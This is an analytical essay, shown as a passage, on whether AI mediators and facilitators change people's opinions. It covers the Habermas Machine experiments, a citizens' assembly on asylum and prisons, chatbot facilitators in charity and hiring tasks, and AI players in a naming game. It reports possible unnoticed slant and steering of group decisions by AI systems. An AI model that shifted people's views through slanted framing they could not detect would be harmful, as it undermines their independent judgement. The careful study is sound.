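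For example, researchers could give everyone the same briefing materials and randomly assign them to read the materials alone, discuss them in a moderated group, or use a mediator. Suppose average support for lowering the voting age starts at 3.5 on the seven-point scale and rises to 3.9 among those who only read, 4.2 in the discussion groups and 4.9 with the mediator. The mediator might have produced the extra 0.7 over the discussion groups by conveying the arguments better, or by writing statements that leaned towards one side. Finding the same average of 4.2 in both conditions would be reassuring but not conclusive, because different people could still have changed their minds for different reasons.

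### Five tests of a change of opinion

No single observation can show that a convergence of opinion is genuine. Even a lasting change is not always well-founded, because people can hold a false belief for years. But researchers could run the five tests below, and a change that passed all of them would be hard to dismiss as an effect of the AI's wording.

- Responsiveness to reasons. Some participants could read a statement with its supporting reasons, while others read one with the same conclusion, length and tone but irrelevant reasons. If both groups move equally far, the reasons probably weren't what moved them. Similarly, people who changed their minds because of a particular claim should reconsider when they learn that it was false.

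- Independence from the system's slant. Researchers could give the same set of opinions to several mediators, built on different language models or deliberately tilted towards one side. If the participants' final positions depend on which mediator they happened to get, the mediator has contributed something that was not in the group's own opinions.

- Persistence. Participants could rate their positions again weeks or months later, alongside a control group, since opinions also drift for unrelated reasons. It would help to ask them why they hold their view. Someone who can still give the reason that moved her has more than a leftover impression of a well-written paragraph.

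- Knowledge of how the text was chosen. Participants could learn that a program wrote many drafts and picked the one it predicted they would like best, and then say whether they stand by their new opinion. Some might retreat only because they distrust algorithms, a tendency that Tessler and colleagues discuss. A comparison group could therefore hear that a human mediator had chosen among drafts in the same way.

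- Freedom to dissent. The ballot could include an option to reject every statement, and members could attach a dissent in their own words at no cost to themselves. If far more people reject the statements once this option exists, some of the earlier endorsement came from having nothing better to choose. If opinions also converge less, some of the people who moved were probably going along with the group.

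## How opinions moved in the Habermas Machine experiments

Participants in the 2024 experiments rated one sentence about each issue before the session and again after it. These ratings are the main evidence on whether anyone changed their mind. Tessler and colleagues combined each group's ratings into a single score, *group agreement*, and most of their claims about reduced division depend on it.

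### What group agreement counts

The score depends only on which side of the sentence people are on, however strongly they feel. If A members of a group agree with the sentence to any extent, D members disagree to any extent, and the group has n members, then

group agreement = 100 × |A − D| / n.

A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. The score rises by 40 points when one person moves from the smaller side to the larger one, and by 20 when she moves only to "neutral".

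The four imaginary groups below use a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

| Ratings before | Ratings after | Group agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 | 6, 6, 5, 5, 2 | 20 → 60 | One person changed sides |
| 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 20 → 20 | Everyone moved towards the middle |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 60 → 100 | Everyone moved up by two points |
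| 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 3, 5, 3 | 20 → 20 | Two people swapped sides |

In the second group, people's opinions moved much closer together, but the group agreement score stayed the same. In the third, the score rose to its maximum even though the dissenter was as far from the others as before. A rise in the score therefore means that more people ended up on the same side, which isn't quite the same as their opinions moving closer together.

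### An average rise of eight points

Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement in three separate sets of groups, or cohorts. The intervals and the last column below are calculated from their estimates and standard errors.

| Cohort | Average rise | 95 per cent interval | Discussions per net change of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 points | 4.9 to 12.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 9.3 points | 6.4 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
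| 3 | 5.9 points | 2.2 to 9.6 | 6.8 |

The average is about 8 points. One person changing sides counts for 40 points, so this equals one net switch in every five discussions among groups of five, or about 4 per cent of individual positions. The effect is small, but it appeared in all three cohorts, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The net figure understates how many people moved, because much of the movement in one direction cancelled out movement in the other. About 77 per cent of rounds began with some disagreement in the group. The side that started as the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

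The share of unanimous groups in the first cohort rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, with similar changes in the other two. A rise this large is compatible with only one switch in five discussions, because a group split four to one needs just one switch to become unanimous. If the whole net gain of 15.8 percentage points came from such groups, it would account for 6.3 of the cohort's 8.6 points of measured convergence. Much of that convergence may well have consisted of the last holdout joining the rest. Those holdouts may have switched because they had the most to learn from the others, or because lone dissenters are the most likely to give in.

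Dropouts could distort the result, because the published graphs of group agreement include only rounds in which all five members were present both before and after. In the round on compulsory voting that *habermas machine* reproduces, four members ended up against fining people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed and had stopped taking part before the critiques. If dissenters often dropped out like this, excluding incomplete groups would make convergence look more common than it was, but it is unclear how often this happened.

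### Who moved, and in which direction

People who endorsed the final group statement more strongly also moved further, on average, towards the views the rest of their group had held at the start. Suppose two women in different groups both start at "disagree", while most of the other members of both groups agree. If one rates the final statement 6 out of 7 and the other rates it 3, the first would typically move further towards agreement.

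Tessler and colleagues say this suggests that a good statement of common ground "is what allowed people to shift their perspective". But the shift could also have caused the endorsement. People rate a statement after reading it, so someone who has already moved toward the group's view will probably like the statement more. More agreeable people may also both endorse statements and adopt other people's views more readily. Comparing each person's answers across their three rounds would control for temperament, but it wouldn't show whether endorsing a statement changed the person's view or the reverse.

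Opinions tended to shift towards the majority. When Tessler and colleagues recoded every position rating as agreement with the side that started out larger, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 68 per cent in the first cohort, with similar results in the others. This can happen without differences narrowing, if members of both camps move in the same direction. The researchers call this "parallel belief updating" and distinguish it from convergence.

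Opinions would probably drift towards the majority whether people were giving in to the majority or learning from each other, so the direction of the drift is not enough to distinguish the two. Learning could have this effect because four people who argue for a view will probably come up with more arguments than one person who argues against it, and their agreement is itself some evidence that they are right.

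### What participants said about their own views

After each round, participants answered a short survey about whether their view had changed. In 30.1 per cent of cases they said it had moved closer to the group's opinion, in 60.3 per cent they reported no change, and in 4.6 per cent they said it had moved in some other way. They also chose the text that best expressed their current perspective, which was the final group statement in 66.6 per cent of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3 per cent.

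People said their view hadn't changed in 60.3 per cent of cases, but they chose their own words over the group statement in only 33.3 per cent. So in at least 27 per cent of cases, someone reported no change of view and still thought the group statement expressed their view better than their own words did.

She might well be right on both counts. She had only a few minutes to write her opinion. The group statement was longer and usually better written, and it may have covered points she agreed with but hadn't thought to mention. Similarly, a solicitor can express a client's grievance better than she could herself, without changing her mind about anything.

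Alternatively, her view may have changed without her noticing, since people often remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. The position ratings could help tell these cases apart. If the people who reported no change gave the same rating before and after, the machine probably just put their view into better words. If their ratings moved towards the group, they were influenced without realizing it. Tessler and colleagues have published both sets of answers, so outside researchers could check.

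In self-reports, 30.1 per cent of participants felt that they had moved closer to the group. That is about 1.5 people in every group of five, compared with a net 0.2 who changed sides. Most of those who felt that they had moved must have stayed on the same side, or been offset by others who moved the opposite way. The process may have softened or qualified many of their opinions rather than reversed them.

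### Reading one another's opinions

Group statements convey other people's views, so perhaps participants would have converged just as much by reading those views directly. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups. These participants wrote their opinions as usual, but then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements.

Their group agreement did not rise. The estimated change was −0.5 points, with an interval of roughly −2.5 to 1.5. The researchers also directly tested the difference between these groups and the mediated ones, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The direct test matters because one result can be significant and another not significant even when the two barely differ.

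On average, the people in this cohort did not converge, even though they answered the same kind of survey twice, wrote down and justified their opinions, and read what others thought. The comparison therefore rules out these steps as sufficient explanations for convergence.

But their sessions differed from the mediated ones in other ways besides lacking a mediator. These participants wrote no critiques, read no revised statements, and never saw a text written on behalf of the whole group. They also read much less. Four opinions of average length come to about 260 words per question, whereas a participant in a full session who read four statements of about 126 words before each of two votes would have read about 1,000. Any of these differences could have affected how opinions moved. A participant who read "We believe that the voting age should stay at 18" might have moved because the statement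 combined everyone's reasons well, because she had spent longer on the question, or because she took the word "we" to mean that the others had already agreed.

The researchers recruited this cohort separately instead of randomly assigning people to one kind of session or the other, so differences between the people or the questions might explain part of the gap. They are less likely to explain all of it, because the results were consistent across the three mediated cohorts.

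The one-page summary of the *Science* paper says that convergence did not occur when people "directly exchanged views, unmediated", but in that exchange nobody could ask a question, answer an objection or concede a point. Groups that talk can converge without a mediator. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested whether reflecting with an AI beforehand improves a discussion. The distance between the most extreme opinions in each group narrowed during the discussion in every condition, including the control. So the 2024 result suggests that silently reading four short paragraphs does little to bring people together, not that they need an AI mediator.

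### Whether human mediators have the same effect

If AI-written text were peculiarly persuasive, a human mediator's statements should produce less convergence. In the experiment comparing the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues looked separately at the rounds in which participants had preferred the human's statement, and found that opinions converged to a similar extent. They suggest that the cause may be caucus mediation itself rather than a special property of the AI. *habermas machine*, whose author also read the paper's supplement, reports that the machine and the human mediators were about equally good at raising group agreement.

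However, this result is hard to interpret because participants read both a human's statement and the machine's in every round. The machine's statement might have influenced them even when they preferred the human's. Tessler and colleagues also describe this analysis as exploratory, meaning that they had not committed to it in advance. In addition, the rounds that humans won were not a random selection. Groups may have preferred the human's statement on easier questions, for example, or when they had an unusually good mediator. A cleaner test would give some groups only human statements and others only the machine's.

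The sessions with human mediators had no critique phase, so if opinions did converge in them, people don't need to write critiques or read revisions to change their views. This makes it a little less likely that the cohort who read each other's opinions failed to converge only because they skipped those steps.

If human and AI mediators have the same effect, AI has no special power over opinion in this setting. Readers might still be responding to the mediator's framing in both cases, because a human mediator can also persuade people by choosing which arguments to include and by writing as though the group already agreed.

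### How much of the change came from selection

Tessler and colleagues also used the three main cohorts for the ablation tests. In the round on compulsory voting, for example, the group read statements from two versions of the machine with a simulated election and two without. So at least some of the people whose opinions converged had read a mixture of statements, only some of which the machine had selected for predicted approval.

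The rise in group agreement is an effect of the whole session, including the writing, the voting, the critiques and all the statements that a participant read. It doesn't show whether people moved any further because the machine had picked the drafts they were predicted to like. This selection clearly raised endorsement, but a group that read sixteen unselected drafts one after another might have converged just as much.

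Researchers might get a first indication from the public data by comparing rounds won by the full machine with rounds won by a version without the election. But groups chose the winners themselves, so the two kinds of round could differ in other ways. To measure the effect of selection properly, researchers would have to randomly assign some groups to read only top-ranked drafts and others to read only randomly picked drafts, keeping everything else the same.

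### Slant in the statements

The mediator could also have changed people's opinions by writing statements that leaned to one side. Tessler and colleagues ran two tests for this, both using the disagreement-to-agreement scale they had derived from text embeddings.

For the main cohorts, the researchers calculated what fraction of each round's statements fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. If people drifted towards the majority because they kept reading majority-leaning text, groups with more of these statements should have drifted further. The estimated relationship was 0.058, with a standard error of 0.07. For the citizens' assembly, the researchers calculated the fraction of statements on the "agree" side and tested whether it predicted the proportion of the group that moved towards that side. This estimate was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07. Neither estimate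 is statistically significant.

| Test | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-leaning statements and movement towards the majority | 0.058 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Agree-leaning statements and movement towards agreement | 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.25 |

The intervals include zero, but they also include effects large enough to matter. The article describes both quantities in the assembly test as proportions. If the estimate is on that scale, a group in which every statement leaned towards "agree" would have up to 25 percentage points more of its members move that way than a group in which none did, or more than one person in a group of five. A smaller and more realistic difference, such as half the statements leaning one way compared with three quarters, would move about 0.14 of a person at the central estimate and 0.31 at the upper limit. The net movement in the main cohorts was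 only about 0.2 of a person per discussion. The tests are therefore too imprecise to show whether slant caused none of the change in opinion or most of it.

Neither test could have detected a slant that had the same direction and size in every group's statements, however strongly it influenced people, because both tests rely on differences between groups. They also count each statement only as being on one side or the other, so a mild preference counts the same as a forceful argument. The embedding scores are a rough measure of what a text supports, and random error in such a measure usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

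The paper's summary goes further than this evidence supports when it says that the shifts in the citizens' assembly "were not attributable to biases in the AI". In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say more cautiously that the analysis "revealed no statistical relationship" between slant and belief change.

They also conclude from the first test that any movement towards the majority came from the contents of the group statements and not from mere exposure to the majority's view. If that is right, people may have found the statements' arguments convincing, so this conclusion is hard to cite as evidence that the text did not persuade them.

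### The citizens' assembly, issue by issue

The virtual citizens' assembly is the best evidence about particular issues, because every group discussed the same nine questions. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that finds participants for citizens' assemblies. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and discussed three questions in each. Group agreement rose significantly, as it had in the main cohorts.

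On some issues, groups that had no contact with each other moved in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
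| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Average ratings rose by 0.58 points on the prison question and 0.51 on asylum, both with a standard error of 0.13. National pride gained as many supporters as prison reform, but the evidence that its ratings changed was weaker, probably because many people moved only slightly across the middle of the scale.

Opinions showed no reliable common shift on the other four questions, which were about universal free childcare from birth, Brexit, the retirement age and the value of the internet. Opposition to free childcare rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the average rating fell by only 0.19, which could be chance. Views on Brexit did not change at all. According to *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), The GovLab's report on a February 2025 talk, a political scientist asked Tessler about polarized topics such as Brexit. Tessler replied that the shifts were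 small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

The most striking change was on asylum, where support for an easier policy rose from 39 per cent to a bare majority of 51 per cent. If all 200 people answered, that is about 24 more supporters. A government that commissioned this assembly would have received opposite answers before and after three fifteen-minute rounds on different topics, only one of them asylum.

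Conformity within each group doesn't easily explain this shift. Fewer than half of the participants supported an easier policy at the start, so if people had gone along with their own group's majority, most groups would probably have become more restrictive. Something must have pushed separate groups the same way. The quality of the arguments could explain it, if people who favoured an easier policy had reasons that the others hadn't heard. In that case deliberation would have worked as intended, and Tessler and colleagues favour an explanation along these lines.

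But the groups also had the same AI mediator, which was the most obvious thing they had in common, since the assembly had no expert witnesses or shared briefing materials. The machine might have made the case for admitting more asylum seekers sound more attractive than the case against in every group, and the researchers' test could not detect a uniform slant of this kind. However, the shifts do not all follow one political line. People who want fewer prisoners and easier asylum are not usually the keenest to encourage national pride, and the movement on childcare, if it was real, went against a policy popular on the left.

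Participants may also have moved towards answers that sounded more generous or thoughtful after writing a reasonable paragraph for strangers to respond to. No comparison assembly discussed the same questions without the machine, so the published results cannot separate these explanations.

Testing nine questions also raises the chance of a false positive, because at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty comes out significant when nothing has changed. Tessler and colleagues describe the question-by-question analysis as exploratory. The results for prisons and asylum would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the three marginal ones might not.

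### Answering the same survey twice

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, even if nothing has happened in between. Someone who is undecided between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" may choose differently depending on her mood. Extreme answers are especially likely to be followed by milder ones, because an extreme answer is partly due to chance. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

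Random variation in people's answers should not by itself raise average group agreement. It can only lower agreement in a unanimous group and only raise it in an evenly split one, but the first survey contains as much of it as the second, so the gains and losses should balance across all the groups. The analysis of majorities is more vulnerable because it focuses on groups that disagreed at the start. On an issue that divides the country evenly, random variation would make a group's initial majority shrink, which is the opposite of what the researchers found. On a one-sided issue, it could make majorities grow a little.

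A related problem is that taking the first survey can affect opinions, for instance by prompting people to think about the issue. Survey researchers call this *panel conditioning*. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) show that it can look like convergence. They studied two large online deliberative polls run with Meta, one in 2022 on the metaverse and one in 2023 on generative AI. The polls randomly assigned thousands of people either to deliberate or only to answer the same surveys twice. Those who only answered the surveys got no briefing materials and had no discussions, but their opinions still moved closer together.

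| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in variance, survey only | −6.8% | −5.8% |
| Typical change in variance, deliberation | −4.0% | −9.3% |
| Questions on which opinions spread out, survey only | 2 of 71 | 1 of 44 |
| Questions on which opinions spread out, deliberation | 28 of 71 | 4 of 44 |

In 2022, the variance of opinions, or how far they spread around their average, typically fell slightly more among people who only filled in two surveys than among people who spent hours in discussion. Without this comparison, a reader would have credited the discussions with bringing people together.

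The same effect probably can't explain most of the 2024 result. A 7 per cent fall in variance reduces the typical distance from the average by only about 3.5 per cent, too little to move many people across the middle of a seven-point scale. The cohort who read each other's opinions is more direct evidence, because they also answered the survey twice, in similar conditions, and their group agreement did not rise. But the *Science* paper describes no exact equivalent of this control, a cohort that only took the surveys.

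Goyal and colleagues also offer a better way to look at convergence, which is to check whether people's order from most to least agreement changes. If everyone in a group moves a fifth of the way towards the group's average, the order stays the same. They argue that conformity or regression to the mean would produce this pattern. If people really reconsider, some sceptics become supporters and some supporters develop doubts, so the order changes even when the spread narrows by the same amount.

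Kendall's τ (tau) measures how far people kept their relative positions between the two surveys. It is the share of all pairs of people whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order reversed, so it equals 1 if nobody changed places. In the 2022 poll, τ was typically 0.296 for people who only took the surveys and 0.248 for those who deliberated, which means that about 35 per cent of pairs changed order without deliberation and about 38 per cent with it. Deliberation increased the reshuffling on 69 of the 71 questions, so the effect was consistent, but comparison with the survey-only group shows that most of the reshuffling would have happened anyway.

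A similar analysis of the Habermas Machine's data would show whether the machine mostly drew people towards the middle of their group or led them to reconsider. Groups of five are small for this purpose, but the data cover more than a thousand rounds. The cohort who read each other's opinions could serve as the comparison group.

*Beyond Polarization* also has some evidence on what moves people in a real discussion. In a third event, with 617 participants, the researchers used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts. Groups moved further towards a proposal when members had spoken in favour of it, and the link was stronger when the speakers gave examples or anecdotes. It also held, a little more weakly, among people who had said nothing on that topic. New ideas did not strengthen the link in the same way. The study was observational, so what people said may have reflected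 their opinions as well as influenced them. Still, researchers could code the opinions and statements in the Habermas Machine's data in the same way, and test whether well-justified statements moved people more than poorly supported ones with the same conclusion.

### Pleasing the researchers, or staying consistent

Participants in an experiment sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and help produce that result, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. In the Habermas Machine sessions, people read a series of statements written to express the group's common view, and the survey at the end of each round let them answer that their view had moved "closer to the group opinion". A participant who wanted to be helpful could easily have concluded that the groups were supposed to move toward agreement.

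The cohort who read each other's opinions is a poor control for demand effects. Its members also knew they were in an experiment, but they had no group statement to move towards, so they would have had fewer hints that convergence was expected. A demand effect could therefore have raised group agreement in the mediated sessions but not in theirs.

The wish to be consistent could have had a similar effect. By the time a participant rated her position again, she had rated her agreement with several group statements, ranked them, chosen between two winners, and reported whether her view had changed. If she had said she agreed with a statement in favour of votes at 16, saying afterwards that she opposed them would have been a little awkward, so she might have adjusted her rating without thinking any further about the issue.

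The order of the questions could help test this. People rated their positions on all three questions at the end of the session, about half an hour after finishing the first question but only minutes after finishing the third. If they were trying to stay consistent with a statement they had just endorsed, or if the statement's effect wore off quickly, their positions should have moved most on the third question. If their positions moved equally on all three, both explanations would be less likely.

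The lack of movement on Brexit does little to rule out the possibility that participants changed their views on other issues to please the researchers. A person with firm views on Brexit would probably resist both a good argument and the wish to be helpful.

Trust in the machine may also have moved opinions, a possibility Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worry that people's evaluations depended on how objective the system seemed, and that people may have trusted it because they misunderstood its design. Someone who thinks an algorithm has neutrally worked out what her group believes may defer to a text that the algorithm chose for its predicted appeal.

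Most participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, which could have affected the main results. The experiment with human mediators is weak evidence that this knowledge doesn't fully explain them, because Google DeepMind did not explicitly tell those participants about an AI and their opinions still seem to have converged. Researchers could test this properly by showing everyone the same statements but telling different groups different things about who wrote them.

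Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, and most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome, according to Tessler and colleagues in 2026. The lack of reported pressure is some evidence against conformity, since a lone dissenter who gives in reluctantly would often notice the pressure. Participants also often said they had learned more about the issue and about other people's views. Learning would be one of the better reasons to change their minds, but feeling that they had learned is weak evidence that they did. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

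### Whether the changes lasted

All the opinion changes reported in the *Science* paper occurred within a session of about an hour. Tessler and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance, so they probably didn't pick a favourable measure after seeing the results, but they reported no analysis of what people thought a week or a month later. In 2026 they called long-term acceptance of an AI-mediated proposal an open empirical question. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the opinion results.

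Opinion changes of this kind can fade quickly. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect was gone within months, but those participants had heard from someone trying to persuade them. A person who has learned that four ordinary people disagree with her, and why, may remember it for longer, or her opinion may shift back when she returns to friends who all share her original view.

The researchers could have tested this in the citizens' assembly, where the same participants met three times, a week apart. Repeating the first week's questions in the third week would have taken a few extra minutes and provided a two-week follow-up. The paper reports no such comparison.

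## Opinion shifts with other AI facilitators and writing aids

In the Habermas Machine's experiments, the AI always contributed a finished text written on the group's behalf. Other researchers have tested AI systems that post messages in a live discussion, join a group as ordinary members, ask people questions in private, or suggest words while someone writes. Comparing these systems helps show which contributions change people's opinions and which change only how they talk.

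### Dividing money among charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put chatbots into live group discussions. Across two experiments, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, every member privately split a notional budget among three of the charities, discussed the choice in a group text chat for five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. Participants knew that groups in closer agreement would have more say over the real donations.

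The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all given the same simple instructions. The second, with 675 people, compared two versions of a Gemini facilitator with no facilitator. One version mainly summarized the discussion. The other looked for common problems, such as people agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and responded with questions and prompts.

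The researchers scored each group's agreement from 0 to 100 by comparing its members' private splits. Agreement rose slightly more with a facilitator, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was little room for improvement, because the typical group already scored about 91 after its first discussion.

The facilitators changed where the money went. Groups with the question-asking version gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget, on average, than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarizing version gave it 3.8 points less. The larger drop is about a sixth of the roughly 33 per cent that each charity would get in an equal three-way split. In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity, but this evidence is weaker because that experiment had no unfacilitated groups of its own.

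Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had eighteen chances to find a difference. The result for the women's fund (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the eighteen comparisons, provided the test accounted for the lack of independence between people who had just agreed on a split.

The researchers noticed in the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated outlying proposals. Suppose two members want to give the women's fund a third of the budget and the other suggests giving it nothing. In an ordinary chat, that suggestion might go unanswered. A recap that lists all three proposals presents zero as an option, and the group may settle nearer to it. The facilitators also tended to shift allocations most for the charities on which people's splits varied most, which fits this explanation.

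But repetition alone doesn't explain why the average fell. Roughly 75 groups discussed each charity under each condition, and the facilitators presumably repeated some unusually high proposals as well as low ones. The effects would tend to cancel out, unless low proposals were more common for the women's fund or the facilitators were more likely to repeat them.

Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many said it had made sure everyone was heard. But in the transcripts, some members still dominated as much as before, and the humans in a group took 14 turns per round instead of 15. When participants rated how far they felt heard on a five-point scale straight after each round, the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. In the first experiment, people preferred Gemini to Claude, even though Gemini wrote about 540 words per five-minute discussion,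 more than twice as many as Claude, while its three human participants wrote about 116 between them. So people can like a facilitator and feel that it includes them, even while it takes up most of the conversation and shifts the result.

### Choosing the best candidate

An experiment on hiring had a very different outcome. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as publications and teaching, and the best candidate had the most exceptional ratings. Everyone could see four attributes, and each member could see two more that the others could not. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because a group can reliably find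 the right answer only by pooling what its members know.

The researchers randomly assigned a third of the groups to no facilitator, a third to a facilitator that messaged the whole group, and a third to one that messaged each member privately. Whenever somebody posted a message, a language model scored how helpful it would be to summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the facilitator sent that kind of message. It could read the discussion but did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the best candidate.

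Groups whose facilitator messaged everyone posted 59 per cent more messages agreeing on a choice than groups without a facilitator, and groups whose facilitator messaged members privately posted 57 per cent more. Final votes were also more often unanimous in groups with a facilitator. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of groups with either kind of facilitator, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without one.

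This measure counts a group as successful only if its vote is correct and unanimous, so a facilitator could improve it just by getting people to agree. Córdova and colleagues do not report how often groups agreed on the wrong candidate, but the odds ratios they give for unanimity imply the following numbers.

| Outcome, out of 46 groups | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
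|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Correct share of unanimous votes | 65% | 70% | 68% |

With either facilitator, 14 or 15 more groups became unanimous than without one, but unanimous groups were right about as often. Eleven more groups agreed on the right candidate, and three or four more agreed on a wrong one, though the increase in wrong agreement is small enough that it could be chance.

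Whether the facilitators improved anyone's judgement also depends on how people voted in the groups that disagreed. Suppose two members choose the best candidate and the third disagrees. The researchers would count this as a failure, although a committee that decided by majority would appoint that candidate. If the third member then gives in, they would count it as a success, even though the majority would have appointed the same person anyway.

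The information that groups shared explains only part of the improvement. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held attributes of the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitation chose correctly as often as those with the shared facilitator, but they mentioned an average of 1.9 such attributes, which was not a reliable increase over groups without a facilitator. All three members had seen enough to identify the best candidate in 15 groups without a facilitator and 12 with private facilitation, yet the groups with private facilitation made 11 more correct choices overall.

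Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people take seriously information that went against their first preference. But the messages may simply have encouraged people to settle on a common choice. In the groups where nobody had seen enough to identify the best candidate, 6 of 11 with a facilitator still chose that candidate unanimously, compared with 1 of 8 without. These numbers are very small, but a group can be right without having found the evidence that would justify its choice.

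### Why only one of them increased agreement

The simplest explanation is that the hiring groups had more room to improve. Half of them disagreed in the final vote when they had no facilitator, while most of the charity groups were already close to full agreement. Sample size is a less likely explanation, because the charity experiment was large enough to detect a small effect.

The tasks also gave people different reasons to change their minds. A colleague who reveals that a job candidate is an exceptional teacher gives the others a fact that helps them find the right answer. But someone who cares more about clean oceans than eye hospitals may learn everything the others know and still want to divide the money differently. The hiring experiment therefore suggests that an AI facilitator can help a group agree when its members have information to share. It provides less evidence about disagreements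 over values, the kind raised by most of the questions that the Habermas Machine's participants discussed.

The facilitators also differed. The one in the hiring experiment could argue for a rival candidate when a consensus formed too quickly, and the discussions lasted at least five minutes instead of at most five. But a good design may not be enough to improve group decisions. Córdova and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues with a similar task, an AI facilitator got groups to share more information without reliably improving their decisions.

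Unlike these facilitators, the one described in *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) asks people to approve a text on the group's behalf, using a procedure close to the Habermas Machine's. Participants chat about a question, and a language model drafts a proposal that each of them accepts or rejects. If anyone rejects it, the model prompts them to explain, picks one of five strategies, such as proposing a compromise or rephrasing the question, and tries again.

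Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles judge success by how closely the final proposal resembles the participants' initial opinions, measured with text embeddings. By this standard, ChatGPT 4.0 did better than two other models and needed fewer attempts. The measure at least doesn't reward persuasion, since a proposal that persuaded people of something new would tend to score worse than one that repeated what they already thought. But it can't detect persuasion either, because it doesn't include participants' opinions after they accept the proposal.

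### AI as an ordinary member of the group

An AI system can influence a group without having a special role. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 played a game in which some players were language models. In each of 40 rounds, players were paired at random, and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure, made from geometric pieces. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. The humans, students at Chinese universities writing in English, earned more money for higher scores. They knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AI players there were.

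| AI players in the group | Human players | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 16 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 12 | 15% lower |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

With three AI players, the group converged more strongly than the all-human group, on descriptions that came mainly from the humans. It converged less with eight or twelve AI players, and strongly again with eighteen, but this time on the AI players' descriptions. The group with three AI players talked about a rabbit sitting down, while the group with eighteen used words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The average score for how far the descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world fell from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

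The AI players had an advantage because they all ran on the same model. Their first descriptions were already much more alike than the humans', and they changed their descriptions less from round to round. A newcomer to an office will probably pick up an odd phrase that most people there use, even if nobody recommends it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a smaller, less consistent one, a group with eight AI players converged about as strongly as the one with eighteen had, and its AI players had less influence on the content.

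The humans in the group with eighteen AI players agreed less with its final description than those in the group with three. They had adopted wording they did not much like. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of consensus may come from conformity more than from persuasion. The researchers also paid people to match their partners, so players had good reason to adopt a partner's wording even if the figure looked no different to them. In terms of the earlier distinction between accepting and believing, the players were building common ground.

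These results are fragile because the researchers tried each proportion in only one group, and the last group had just six humans. Most of the statistical tests compare people within groups, so they don't measure how much two groups with the same number of AI players would differ. By chance, one group of humans might settle on a rabbit and another on a kneeling man. The drop at eight AI players and the recovery at eighteen could partly reflect such chance differences, but chance is a less likely explanation for the change from animals to geometry because that change is so large.

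A mediator differs from these AI players in that it doesn't have to outnumber anyone. It writes every text that the whole group sees.

### An AI that only asks questions

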